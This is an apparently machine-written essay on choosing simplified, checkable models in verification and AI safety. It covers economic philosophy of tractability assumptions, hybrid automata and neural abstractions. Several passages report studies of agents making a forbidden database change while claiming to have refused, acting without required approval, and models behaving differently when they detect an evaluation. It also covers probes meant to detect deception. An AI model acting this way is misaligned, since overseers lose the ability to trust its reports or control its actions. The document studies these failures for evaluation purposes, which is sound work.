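# Choosing Simplified Models Because They Can Be Verified

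## Proving something about a model instead of the system

Scientists and engineers often study one thing to learn about another. For example, they put a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to learn about the full-sized car, and they experiment on fruit flies to learn about human biology (*Models in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Philosophers call this "surrogative reasoning", a term that the encyclopedia's *Scientific Representation* credits to Swoyer (1991).

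Nobody can watch every flight an autopilot might make or trace by eye the billions of numbers inside a large language model, and few companies would give an untested AI agent access to their live email. Researchers in formal verification and AI safety therefore study something simpler that they can check, and they often choose it mainly for that reason. When they do, they are relying on a tractability assumption, which is one they adopt because they could not solve the problem without it, not because they believe it.

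The *real system* is what researchers want to draw a conclusion about, such as a physical machine, a trained network, or an AI agent in use. The *surrogate* is the simpler model they analyse in its place. A *property* is the precise statement they hope to establish, for instance that an aircraft never enters a certain region of the sky. *Verification* means establishing a property by proof or by checking every case. Checking only a sample of cases, however large, is *testing*. *Transfer* is the step from a conclusion about the surrogate to the same conclusion about the real system.

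With these terms the whole inference fits in three lines:

1. The surrogate has the property.
2. The surrogate stands in relation R to the real system.
3. Therefore the real system has the property.

R is a placeholder for a relation between the model and the system, such as "differs by at most 0.1 at every point of this region" or "gave the same answers on the thousand inputs tested". The conclusion may follow from one of these but not the other. The argument depends on the second line, since someone can prove the first line beyond dispute and still learn nothing about the real system.

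Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through water can measure the model's resistance directly, but they cannot multiply the result by a hundred to get the ship's. The two resistances are related in a complicated, nonlinear way, and *Models in Science* notes that the exact relation often emerges only from a thorough study of the situation. The measurement establishes a fact about the model, and the study establishes how that fact bears on the ship. An engineer who skipped the study could reason correctly from the measurement and still get the wrong figure for the ship. *Scientific Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* (2022) allows that an inference can follow correctly from the way a user interprets a model and still reach a wrong conclusion about the world.

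### Three surrogates

The oldest of the three cases comes from control engineering. A differential equation, written dx/dt = f(x), gives the rate at which a system's state x changes; for a pendulum, the state is its angle and its speed. A trajectory is a solution of the equation, the path the state follows over time from a given start. The pendulum is nonlinear because gravity's pull on it varies with the sine of the angle, whose graph is a curve. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) ask whether any trajectory that starts in a set of permitted initial states ever reaches a set of bad ones. No procedure can answer that for every nonlinear equation, so they replace f with a neural network N. A neural network is a function built in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple function. Theirs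 uses the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Since the ReLU's graph consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise-linear, meaning that it divides the space of states into flat-sided regions and is a straight-line (affine) function within each. Relation R is a guarantee that f and N never differ by more than a fixed amount ε within the region of interest. Abate and colleagues then let the surrogate's rate of change differ from N by up to ε at every moment, so that it has every trajectory of the original and possibly more (an over-approximation). The "real system" here is itself an equation that describes a machine, so R does not cover any difference between the equation and the machine.

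In the second case the real system is a neural network, and the question is what its internal state contains. As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took the activations h at a single layer and trained a separate classifier on them, softmax(Wh + b). This classifier forms weighted sums of the activations, adds constants, and converts the totals into probabilities for each possible label. They compared these linear probes to thermometers, because the probes take readings at many points in the network without disturbing it. Safety researchers now hope to use probes to detect more worrying things than the class of an image, such as deception. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive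 arguments that language models had written. The best probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but on the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, they did no better than chance. The weighted sum is the surrogate, but people would like to draw conclusions about the network, for example that it represents its own deception and that an alarm based on the probe would go off when it matters.

The last case concerns AI agents, language models that use tools to run commands, edit files and send messages. Here the agent's surroundings are simplified, but the agent itself is not. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) places agents in an imaginary software start-up with an intranet, mock data and colleagues played by other language models. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) adapts some of its websites for safety tests that might induce an agent to leak a private key or delete a protected file.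 *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) simplifies further by simulating the tools too, so that they update a record in the computer's memory and return invented observations without touching any real service. Much red-teaming takes place in settings like these. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, "often in a controlled environment". Relation R would have to be that the agent behaves in the mock workplace as it would in a real one.

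### What "checkable" means in each case

A computer can settle the safety question for all of the piecewise-linear surrogate's states and trajectories, of which there are infinitely many. Simulation cannot, because any number of runs may miss the unsafe one. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, therefore insist on formal proof, as Abate and colleagues did before them. To establish relation R, their software searches for a counterexample, a point at which f and N differ by more than ε. The search is exhaustive, so if it finds nothing, no such point exists. To check safety, Abate and colleagues use another program that follows whole sets of states through the surrogate up to a chosen time limit, which is feasible because the surrogate's pieces are affine. The result is a theorem about the surrogate within the region considered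 and that time limit.

A linear probe can be checked in a weaker sense, without proving anything about all inputs. Training one is a convex problem, so the training procedure can't get stuck in a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. The probe's error can then be measured on held-out examples, which were not used in training. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that this error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output, with almost no increases along the way.

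The probe is kept simple because a powerful classifier might learn the concept by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Having too many weights can cause the same problem. To test for it, researchers can retrain the probe on random labels to see how much it can memorise, or they can shrink it. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe for the concept of ambition still reached at least 75% accuracy with 40 parameters, where the full version could use 4,096. Even so, a low error can be misleading. When Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained digit-recognition network, test error dropped from 8% to 2% across its layers, because random transformations of an image can make it easier to classify.

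The held-out error measures the probe. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states that a classifier's ability to decode a feature does not imply that the model relies on it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports an experiment in which disabling the components that fed only the probe's score made the score collapse but left the model's output mostly unchanged. Disabling the components that fed only the output changed the output every time but hardly moved the score. So line one of the inference can hold for a probe even when relation R, in the form a safety engineer would want, does not.

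A mock workplace is "checkable" when its runs can be repeated and have a known right answer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes testers wiping and reloading the environment before each trial, then grading what changed. To learn whether the agent sent an email, they check the mock mail server's log instead of asking the agent. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, rebuilt their mock pharmaceutical company three times and confirmed by digital fingerprint that every file matched. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, shows why grading by outcome is useful: models of one family made a forbidden change to a database while declaring that they had refused, so anyone reading the transcript would have marked those runs as safe.

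An outcome check can also miss unsafe behaviour, because it detects only harm that was done. Vijayvargiya and colleagues graded each run with both a script that inspected the final state and a language model that read the agent's reasoning and actions. Among the runs of OpenAI's o3-mini that reached a risky point, the script found unsafe outcomes in 32% and the language model found unsafe behaviour in 73%. The second figure was higher partly because it included failed attempts.

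Convenience also shapes what the tests measure. Hua and Lian gave agents either a handful of files that an expert had picked for the task, as most benchmarks do, or every file the employee in question could have seen, which meant 775 files for some jobs. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the hand-picked files and 68.0% with the full set. They found the evidence they needed less often with the full set, but when they found it, they did about equally well in both conditions. Both figures are repeatable, but the lower one probably better reflects office work, although that company too is a reconstruction.

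### "Never" and "can happen"

Whether a conclusion transfers from the model to the system also depends on its logical form. The claim that an aircraft never enters the bad region is about all of its behaviours, so a single exception refutes it, whereas one example is enough to establish that an agent can delete the customer records.

If a surrogate has every behaviour of the real system, then proving that the surrogate never does something bad proves the same of the real system. The surrogate may also have behaviours that the real system lacks, so a bad behaviour found in the surrogate may not exist in the real system. Grumberg (2022), in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, gives the example of an American traffic light that runs from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose an engineer simplifies it by merging green and yellow into one state called "go".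 The real light passes from green to yellow, so the simplified one must allow a step from "go" to "go", which it can repeat for ever. The surrogate therefore violates the property that the light always returns to red, although the real light satisfies it. Grumberg calls such a false alarm a spurious counterexample. The engineer then has to put some detail back into the model and try again.

Proving that something can happen requires the opposite kind of surrogate, one whose behaviours all belong to the real system even if many are missing. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) builds both kinds for the same software. Its "may" model holds all the real behaviours plus some spurious ones, and its "must" model holds only behaviours guaranteed to be real. An error found in the "must" model is therefore a real error, but finding none there does not show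 that the software has none. O'Hearn (2020) developed a program logic on the same principle as the "must" model, for showing that a fault can occur, and recalls Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs well but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

A linear probe tests only whether a linear classifier can recover a concept from a given layer. Low held-out error shows that one can. High error, given enough data, is decent evidence that none can, but the network may still store the concept in some other form.

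A mock workplace fits neither pattern, because nobody can guarantee that it includes all of an agent's real behaviours or only those. One bad run shows that the agent can produce that sequence of actions, but whether it ever would at work depends on whether a similar enough situation arises there. Testing can at best put an upper limit on how often an agent does something, not prove that it never does. Khurdi gave agents a task that required them to stop and wait for a board's approval, and Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without it in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single trial has an 84% chance of showing no violation, and it takes 18 independent trials to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%.

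Rarer failures take more tests to rule out. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model cannot do something as a statistical test of whether its success rate is below a stated threshold. They find that several widely cited evaluations ran too few trials to support the claims based on them. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model causes harm on 1% of prompts, 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harm below 5%. Public benchmarks of 520 prompts already exist, but for a harm rate of one in 100,000, the same calculation gives about 300,000 prompts.

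Kaur sets three conditions for inferring a system's behaviour in use from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must resemble those the system will meet, and passing must reflect a lasting trait of the system rather than skill at passing. The last two conditions restate relation R, and more trials in the same mock workplace don't help establish them. There is already some doubt about the third condition because, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

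## Ease of analysis as a reason for choosing a model

Economists argued about such choices long before there were AI agents to test. In 1932 Joan Robinson, then a young theorist at Cambridge, asked two questions about any set of economic assumptions: "are they tractable? and: do they correspond to the real world?" Cherrier quotes the passage in *The Price of Virtue*, a history of how economists have used the word "tractable". Robinson warned that assumptions simple enough to manage are likely to be unreal. She chose the manageable ones anyway, called the choice a matter of temperament, and hoped for better techniques later.

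An economist can answer Robinson's first question just by trying to solve the model. Answering the second requires evidence about the economy, which a neat solution doesn't provide.

### Four ways to defend a false assumption

The exact definition of a tractability assumption came out of a dispute about whether false assumptions matter. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that they do not, provided the model predicts well. In 1981 the philosopher Alan Musgrave replied that one false sentence can stand for several different claims, and that those claims should be true. Mäki illustrates this in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* with the sentence "the economy is closed", meaning that a country has no imports or exports. This is literally false of nearly every country.

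An economist who writes that an economy has no foreign trade may mean that trade has too little effect to matter for the purpose at hand. Musgrave called this a negligibility assumption. It is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, which depends more on trade, and whether it holds also depends on how accurate the forecast has to be. The economist may instead mean that the model applies only to countries that do not trade, which is a domain assumption. Mäki renamed it an applicability assumption and extended it to countries whose trade is negligible. Musgrave's third type, the heuristic assumption, simplifies the development of a theory, as when a textbook leaves out trade in the early chapters and adds it later. Mäki calls this an early-step assumption because it is defined by being dropped later.

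Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, added the tractability assumption to earlier lists and separated two levels that those lists had conflated. A first-order assumption states that some factor is absent or has no effect. A second-order assumption gives the reason for imposing it. Strictly, a tractability assumption is the second-order claim that a certain problem would be intractable without a certain first-order assumption. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, calls a problem intractable if it has no solution within reach, and more tractable if an assumption makes the solution easier or more efficient.

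Hindriks's example is Newton, who worked out each planet's path as if no other planet were pulling on it. The mathematics for handling the other planets came only after his death. The first-order assumption that no other planet pulls on this one is false, but the second-order assumption that Newton could not have solved the problem without it is true. Most later writers apply the name to the first-order assumption itself, which is looser but convenient.

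Mäki accepts that some assumptions are made to keep a problem solvable, but denies that this can justify them by itself. Whether an assumption makes a problem solvable is a fact about researchers and their tools. Mäki compares it to the fact that an assumption helps to get a paper into a particular journal. Either fact may be true and may explain why the assumption is there, but the assumption is still false and the worry about it remains. Claims of negligibility and applicability can remove the worry because they are partly about the real economy.

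Newton ignored the pull between planets because including it made the mathematics too hard. His predictions were still good because, as Mäki points out in *Realistic realism about unrealistic models*, that pull is for most purposes negligibly small beside the pull of the sun. If the planets had been much heavier, Newton would have had the same reason to ignore it, but his predictions would have been much worse.

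Mäki and Hindriks also disagree about what should happen to such assumptions. Hindriks holds that anyone who wants true theories will want to drop them, since they are not even approximately true. He would replace the early-step category with the new one. Mäki keeps the two categories separate. If a factor left out for convenience turns out to be negligible, there may be no reason ever to put it back. Mäki seems right, although someone has to check that the factor is negligible, and the convenience of leaving it out makes it tempting to skip the check.

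### How an assumption can show up in the result

Hindriks's main case is the method that Robert Solow published in 1957 for measuring productivity growth. Solow took the growth of output and subtracted the growth of labour and capital, weighting each by its share of total cost. To calculate those shares one needs the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, and statistical agencies do not generally report it. Under perfect competition, however, marginal cost equals price, which anyone can look up. Solow therefore assumed perfect competition, along with constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). The formula then becomes

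measured productivity growth = q − s × n

where q is the growth of output per unit of capital, n is the growth of labour per unit of capital, and s is labour's share of income. If firms in fact charge μ times their marginal cost, the correct formula is q − μ × s × n.

Suppose that true productivity growth is a steady 0.4% a year, that labour's share is 0.6 and that prices are 20% above marginal cost, so μ is 1.2. In a boom n is 5%, so q is 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.6 × 5, or 4.0%. Solow's formula gives 4.0 − 0.6 × 5, or 1.0%. In a recession n is −5%, q is −3.2%, and the formula gives −0.2%. The formula therefore makes productivity growth appear to rise and fall with the business cycle, although true growth is constant.

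American productivity, measured by Solow's method, rises in booms and falls in recessions. In the 1980s the economist Robert Hall argued that at least part of this pattern was an artefact of assuming perfect competition. He dropped that assumption to estimate how far prices exceeded marginal cost, but he had to assume instead that productivity growth was constant apart from random variation. In 1995 Roeger found a method that needed neither assumption. Hindriks takes this sequence as evidence that economists care whether their assumptions are true and that relaxing tractability assumptions is an important source of progress.

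Hall's replacement also shows why it can be hard to tell a tractability assumption from a negligibility assumption by looking at the model. Hall believed that productivity shocks were not an important source of economic fluctuations, so Hindriks classes it as a negligibility assumption for Hall. Economists who disagree with Hall and think that such shocks drive the business cycle could adopt the same equation only for convenience, if at all.

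### Simplifications that outlive their excuse

Robinson expected better techniques to make the simplifications unnecessary. According to *Deidealization*, an influential defence of idealised models rests on a similar hope that a science will correct their distortions as it advances. Cherrier finds that this often doesn't happen and describes a "tractability trap", in which an assumption is introduced as a stopgap, others build on it, and it hardens into a convention that keeps economists from pursuing some questions.

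One example is the representative agent, a single imaginary household that stands for everyone in the economy. It made macroeconomic models with rational expectations solvable, but models with only one household can't show how a shock changes the distribution of income and wealth. A well-known model of taxation implied that the best tax on capital is zero. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez considered that conclusion unrealistic and attributed the model's continued use to the lack of a tractable alternative. Paul Krugman defended simplifying assumptions as virtues, but admitted that economists have made some silly assumptions so often that these "come to seem natural".

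In 1943 the Australian economist Ronald Walker disputed the claim that realistic assumptions were too complicated to handle. Walker thought economists left them out because they conflicted with established theories. If Walker was right, economists can call an assumption "intractable" when they actually object to its implications, and better mathematics would not lead them to adopt it.

Cherrier distinguishes three kinds of tractability, which can help identify what would free a field from a trap. *Theoretical* tractability means that someone can solve and manipulate the model, traditionally with pencil and paper. *Empirical* tractability means that researchers can measure or estimate the model's quantities, as Solow's assumption of perfect competition allowed. *Computational* tractability means that available computers can do the calculations. Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote in 1979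 that most applied work used linear models for technical reasons alone. They added that more general models raised no new statistical principles, "only a much higher computer bill". Cherrier warns that the three kinds overlap in practice and that economists have disagreed about what counts as solving a model. In the 1970s Joseph Stiglitz thought simulations were more ambiguous than direct analysis, and in the 1990s Kenneth Judd complained that journal editors were slow to accept numerical results as adequate proof.

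These kinds of tractability apply fairly well to the simplified models used in AI safety. Piecewise-linear models mainly offer computational tractability, because they suit the programs that check them, while linear probes and mock workplaces mainly offer empirical tractability, because they produce something to measure. Faster computers may therefore reduce the need for piecewise-linear models without much changing the need for probes and mock workplaces. The habit of giving office agents a few well-chosen files, which Hua and Lian found in most benchmarks, may also be becoming a trap.

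### Can rigour steer research?

Mäki describes a problem worse than a few outdated assumptions. When researchers repeatedly choose convenience over what they believe about the world, "the values of formal rigor take over" and begin to determine what the field studies. Mäki's example is development economics. Many economists who worked on poor countries believed that growth there led to further growth and that markets were far from perfect. A few decades ago, nobody had the mathematics to include increasing returns and imperfect competition in a model of the whole economy, so economists continued to leave both out of their formal models.

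Mäki warns of "substitute systems", models that researchers examine for their own sake, no longer asking whether they resemble anything real. The same equations can serve as a surrogate or a substitute, so an outsider can't always tell from a paper which it is. Mäki conjectures that very demanding mathematics makes substitution more likely because it draws attention away from the real system, but offers no data for this.

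The standard defense of simplified models is that people can't learn anything from a model they can't solve. The biologist Richard Levins made this argument in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). According to *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?* (Fuller, 2025), Levins estimated that a population model without simplifications might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations. Biologists could not solve them, and even if they could, the answers would have no meaning for them. The economist Paul Samuelson later endorsed the biologist Peter Medawar's maxim that science must deal with what it can manage.

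This reply works against critics who want models without simplifications, but Mäki isn't one of them. He regards unrealistic models as indispensable and thinks the tension between convenience and conviction drives much of the progress in economics. In the development case, economists did eventually get the tools they needed, and newer theories of growth and trade include the increasing returns that older ones left out. But the reply doesn't show that the simplification that makes a model solvable also leaves its answer unchanged. Levins recognized this problem and proposed a way to test for it.

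### Changing the assumptions to see whether the result survives

Levins's proposal was to treat the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If they all agree, their common result probably does not come from any one simplification. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, give the fullest defence of this method for economics, where it goes by the name of derivational robustness. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

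1. Several models share a core C, the causes that the modeller believes are really at work. Each adds its own tractability assumptions, V₁, V₂ and so on.
2. The result Q follows from C together with V₁, from C together with V₂, and so on through the set.
3. The modeller has no reason to think that if one V distorts the result, the others distort it in the same way.
4. So Q probably depends on C, and not on the falsehoods in any particular V.
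5. C is true, or close enough, of the real system.
6. So Q deserves more confidence as a claim about the real system than a single model could give it.

Kuorikoski and colleagues include "probably" in step 4 because nobody can list every possible V, let alone try them all. The support therefore comes in degrees, and their claim is weaker than the way people often summarise it, that a result which survives a change of assumptions does not depend on them. Occasionally a modeller can show that an assumption is unnecessary, as when a result first proved for a straight-line relation, Y = aX with a above zero, turns out to hold whenever Y increases with X.

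Their main illustration is Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. To avoid modelling a transport industry as well, Krugman assumed that part of each shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg. He also assumed that consumers' preferences take a particular mathematical form. In 2002 Ottaviano and co-workers used linear transport costs and a different form of preferences instead. Industry still clustered when economies of scale were large, firms had strong market power and transport was cheap. Neither set of assumptions is more realistic, and they distort the economy in different ways, so the shared result is some reason to think that the clustering comes from the causes the two models have in common.

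Critics have criticized the inference from the models to the world. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement among models may reflect only something the models share. Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that robustness is no substitute for empirical evidence. They say it can raise confidence in Q only if there was already some reason to believe C, which is why step 5 needs independent support. Step 3 can also fail. Kuorikoski and colleagues cite William Wimsatt's example from biology, in which several evolutionary models all implied that selection between groups has no effect. Wimsatt traced this result to an implicit assumption that all the models shared.

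In 2017, Chiara Lisciandra objected to step 2, arguing that modellers often cannot change a tractability assumption without changing the rest of the model. As Cherrier reports the argument, the iceberg assumption gives transport costs a curved shape that fits the model's increasing returns, imperfect competition and consumer preferences, so an economist who removes it has to rebuild the whole model. In *Model robustness in economics*, O'Loughlin (2022) raises the general worry that after replacing an assumption, modellers may no longer be able to say they are evaluating the same model.

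The 2002 study partly supports both sides. It dropped the iceberg assumption, and the result survived. But it also changed consumer preferences, which made prices behave differently throughout the model. If the result had disappeared, nobody could have said which change was responsible. Since it survived, the natural reading is that neither change mattered, although their effects could have cancelled out. Lisciandra's point therefore limits what economists can learn about a single assumption more than it weakens their confidence in the result.

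Fuller asks whether tractability assumptions are the right target for robustness analysis. Calling an assumption a tractability assumption explains why someone made it, but it is more useful to know whether a better one is available. Biologists often treat a population as a continuous quantity because the equations are easier, though they know that animals come in whole numbers. Newton's successors likewise knew about the other planets that their models left out. In such cases the right test is to put the correct assumption in and see what changes, and agreement among several wrong models adds little. Robustness analysis is suited to cases such as the form of consumer preferences, where there may be no single correct alternative. Fuller does not deny that the method can work there, and objects only to applying it to every tractability assumption.

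This is a useful way to sort surrogates in AI safety. An engineer with a piecewise-linear model usually still has the equation it replaced, and can measure the difference directly instead of comparing five approximations with one another. The designer of a mock office has no complete description of real offices to compare it with, so trying several different mock offices is a reasonable second best. But if all of them are unrealistically tidy, their results may agree only because of that tidiness.

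### Building the system so that it can be checked

Engineers sometimes avoid part of the problem by changing the real system instead of the model. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) with a method called VIPER. They start with a neural network that has learned by trial and error to play a game or balance a pole. The network's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, is hard to verify, so VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate it. The tree picks an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the ball is left of a certain point.

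Training a tree only on the network's own games would not be enough, because the tree's small mistakes soon lead to positions that the network never reaches. VIPER therefore lets the current tree play, records the positions it reaches, labels each one with the move the network would choose, and trains a new tree on the enlarged collection. It gives more weight to positions where a wrong move would reduce future reward more, according to the network's estimates. After several rounds it keeps the tree that performs best.

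The three researchers proved that one such tree never loses a toy version of Pong, the video game in which a paddle returns a ball. They proved that another, which balances a pole on a moving cart, brings the pole back from small disturbances. For a third, which plays a variant of the Atari version of Pong, they proved that small changes in the input do not change the chosen action. In all three tasks the tree performed as well as the network.

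In VIPER, the tree itself runs the system, so the proof about the tree holds even where the tree and the network disagree. If the network ran the system and the tree merely stood in for it, someone would also have to show that the two always act alike, or at least that their differences are harmless. The drawback is that the tree has to be good enough for the job. In the Atari task, it received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle rather than the raw picture, so a separate program had to extract those numbers from the screen, and the proof does not cover that program.

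Even when the policy is a simple tree, a proof about it may rely on an inexact model of its surroundings. Whether a tree ever loses at Pong depends partly on how the ball moves, so the proof needs equations for the ball. In the toy game those equations are piecewise-linear, and they are exact because they are the game's rules. The stability proof for a pole on a cart uses a polynomial approximation of more complicated equations. A physical cart would add friction, worn wheels and late sensor readings. The Atari proof needs no model of the game because it concerns only the tree's inputs and outputs, so it does not show that the tree will win.

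## Piecewise-linear dynamics and models that include every real behaviour

The rules of the toy Pong game in the VIPER proofs made it piecewise-linear. A jet engine is not piecewise-linear, so an engineer must replace its equations with piecewise-linear ones before using the same kind of software on it. This makes the model less accurate, and even then computers cannot answer every question about it.

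### What a computer can decide

Verifiers usually describe such a model as a hybrid automaton, which combines continuous variables with a finite set of modes. A heating system with a thermostat has two modes, on and off. The temperature follows a different equation in each mode, and the system switches modes when the temperature crosses a threshold. Reachability is the safety question of whether a permitted starting state can lead to a bad state. It is decidable for a class of automata if some program can answer it correctly in finite time for every automaton in the class.

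*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) shows where the question stops being decidable. It was already known to be decidable for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same rate. The paper extends this result to initialised rectangular automata by translating any such automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. In a rectangular automaton, each variable's rate of change stays within a fixed interval in each mode. For example, the water in a tank might fall at 2 to 4 centimetres a second with a valve in one position and rise at 1 to 3 in the other. "Initialised" means that a variable receives a new value whenever its interval changes. This is a severe restriction for physical systems, since turning a valve doesn't reset the water level.

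Adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to a timed automaton makes reachability undecidable. The automaton can then imitate a simple computer with two counters, and no program can tell for every such computer whether it will ever halt. *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013) cites a similar result for systems with three or more variables that change at a constant rate within each region. A time limit makes the problem decidable only in some cases. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that reachability within a fixed time is decidable for rectangular automata without resets if no variable can decrease, but undecidable if variables can both rise and fall.

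Making a model piecewise-linear therefore does not guarantee an answer. In practice, programs for models with affine pieces compute a set that contains all the reachable states and usually some unreachable ones, so they can prove a model safe but may also raise false alarms. Affine pieces help because programs can find such sets with little computation and without including too many unreachable states.

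### Following a set by its corners

The reason is geometric, as the survey *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) explains. A convex polytope is a flat-sided shape without dents, such as a triangle or a box, and its corners determine it completely. If a system moves in steps by a linear rule, from x to Ax, the rule turns a polytope into another polytope, whose corners are among the images of the old ones. A program can follow the infinitely many states in a square by moving its four corners. For a differential equation dx/dt = Ax, a suitable matrix does the same for any chosen time step, and the program enlarges the result to cover the states between steps. A nonlinear rule bends the edges, so the corners no longer determine the shape.

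Disturbances make the calculation harder. If an outside push can move the state at every step by any amount within a second polytope, the program has to add each corner of that polytope to each corner of the first. A square of states with a square of possible pushes produces about 4.2 million candidate corners after ten steps. The program can instead move each face outwards, which keeps the shape simple but adds error each time. A better method stores the sum without computing it. An early prototype of that method followed a linear system with 200 variables for 1,000 steps within two minutes, and the verification tool SpaceEx now uses a version of it. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) reports reaching a billion dimensions in an extreme case where the problem had enough structure to exploit. By contrast, when Abate and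 colleagues published their method, the largest nonlinear model in the field's annual competition had seven variables.

Hybridisation converts a nonlinear model into a hybrid automaton with simpler pieces. The traditional method cuts the space of states into boxes, replaces f in each box with an affine function, and allows for the largest error in that box. The number of boxes soon becomes unmanageable. With ten divisions per variable, three variables need 1,000 boxes and seven need ten million, and a set of states can pass from one box into many neighbours at once. The 2014 survey calls fixed grids impractical beyond three dimensions. *Synthesis for Constrained Nonlinear Systems using Hybridization and Robust Controllers on Simplices* (2011), which uses triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, likewise recommends its method only for small systems. One remedy is to build a box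 around the current set of states and replace it when the set starts to leave. Another is to fit the shapes of the pieces to f, so fewer are needed.

### Training a network to choose the pieces

Abate and colleagues do this by training a ReLU network. One of their test cases is a model of a jet engine with two variables:

x' = −y − 1.5x² − 0.5x³ − 0.1

y' = 3x − y

The system starts with x between 0.45 and 0.50 and y between −0.60 and −0.55. The question is whether, within 1.5 units of time, it can enter a bad region where x is between 0.3 and 0.35 and y is between 0.5 and 0.6.

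They first compute f, the right-hand side of the equations, at a sample of points. They then train the network N by gradient descent, adjusting its weights little by little to reduce its error on the sample. Next they choose a bound ε, for instance slightly above the largest error seen so far, and use a solver called dReal to search the region exhaustively for a point where |f(x) − N(x)| exceeds ε. If the solver finds one, the program adds that point and others nearby to the sample and trains the network again. This loop, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, ends when the solver proves that no such point exists. ε is then a uniform error bound, meaning that the error is at most ε at every point of the region.

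A model with a low average error can still have large errors at some points. Mathiesen and colleagues examined a network that predicts 50 successive states of a small nonlinear system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002. Their software certified the network on 99.03% of the region, but also found 29 counterexamples with an error above the permitted 0.1.

Once the bound is in place, a program converts the network into a hybrid automaton. Each ReLU neuron has two settings, passing on its input or outputting zero, and each combination of settings that occurs gives one of the network's affine regions. The program makes each region a mode and adds transitions between neighbouring regions. The jet-engine network had 26 neurons, which could have about 67 million combinations of settings, but only eight occurred in the region of interest. The program finds these by going through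 the neurons one at a time and dropping any partial combination that no state can produce.

Finally, SpaceEx computes the reachable states, with a disturbance of up to ε added to the affine equations. For the jet engine, none of these states were in the bad region, so the surrogate was safe.

### Why a proof of safety transfers

The conclusion about the surrogate carries over to the original equation because of a theorem with a short proof.

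**Theorem.** Suppose |f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε at every point x of a region. Then every trajectory of x' = f(x) within that region is also a trajectory of x' = N(x) + d, where the disturbance d may vary over time in any way that keeps |d| ≤ ε.

**Proof.** Take any trajectory x(t) of the original equation and define d(t) = f(x(t)) − N(x(t)). Then x'(t) = f(x(t)) = N(x(t)) + d(t), so x(t) satisfies the surrogate's equation. The trajectory stays in the region, so |d(t)| ≤ ε at every moment.

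If the original had a trajectory from a permitted start to a bad state, the surrogate would have it too, so proving that the surrogate has no such trajectory proves that the original has none. The surrogate is an over-approximation, and the method is sound because it never classifies an unsafe equation as safe. The method is also incomplete, because the surrogate's extra trajectories can cause false alarms, as in the traffic-light example.

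The proof requires nothing of f except the bound, so f need not be smooth. It does not show that a trajectory of N without the disturbance stays close to the original one, since small errors can grow over time. If the original equation already has an unknown disturbance of size up to δ, the solver has to certify the tighter bound ε − δ, so that ε covers both the approximation error and that disturbance.

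### A worked example

Consider the equation x' = −x² for x between 0 and 1. From a starting value x₀, the exact solution is x₀ / (1 + x₀t), which falls towards zero but never gets there. Suppose that an engineer cannot solve the equation and replaces the curve −x² by two chords, straight lines that join points on the curve:

N(x) = −0.5x for x from 0 to 0.5

N(x) = 0.5 − 1.5x for x from 0.5 to 1

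Together, the two lines equal −0.5x − ReLU(x − 0.5), which is a small ReLU network. On the left piece, the gap f(x) − N(x) is x(0.5 − x), which reaches its maximum of 0.0625 at x = 0.25. On the right piece, the gap is (x − 0.5)(1 − x), which has the same maximum at x = 0.75. So ε = 0.0625, and the surrogate is x' = N(x) + d, with d anywhere between −0.0625 and 0.0625.

The engineer first wants to prove that if x starts between 0.5 and 0.6, it never exceeds 0.65. To exceed 0.65, x would have to rise through it. N is −0.475 there, so even with the largest upward disturbance the surrogate's velocity is −0.4125. Every trajectory of the surrogate is therefore falling at 0.65, and none can rise above it. By the theorem, the same is true of the original equation, whose velocity at 0.65 is −0.4225.

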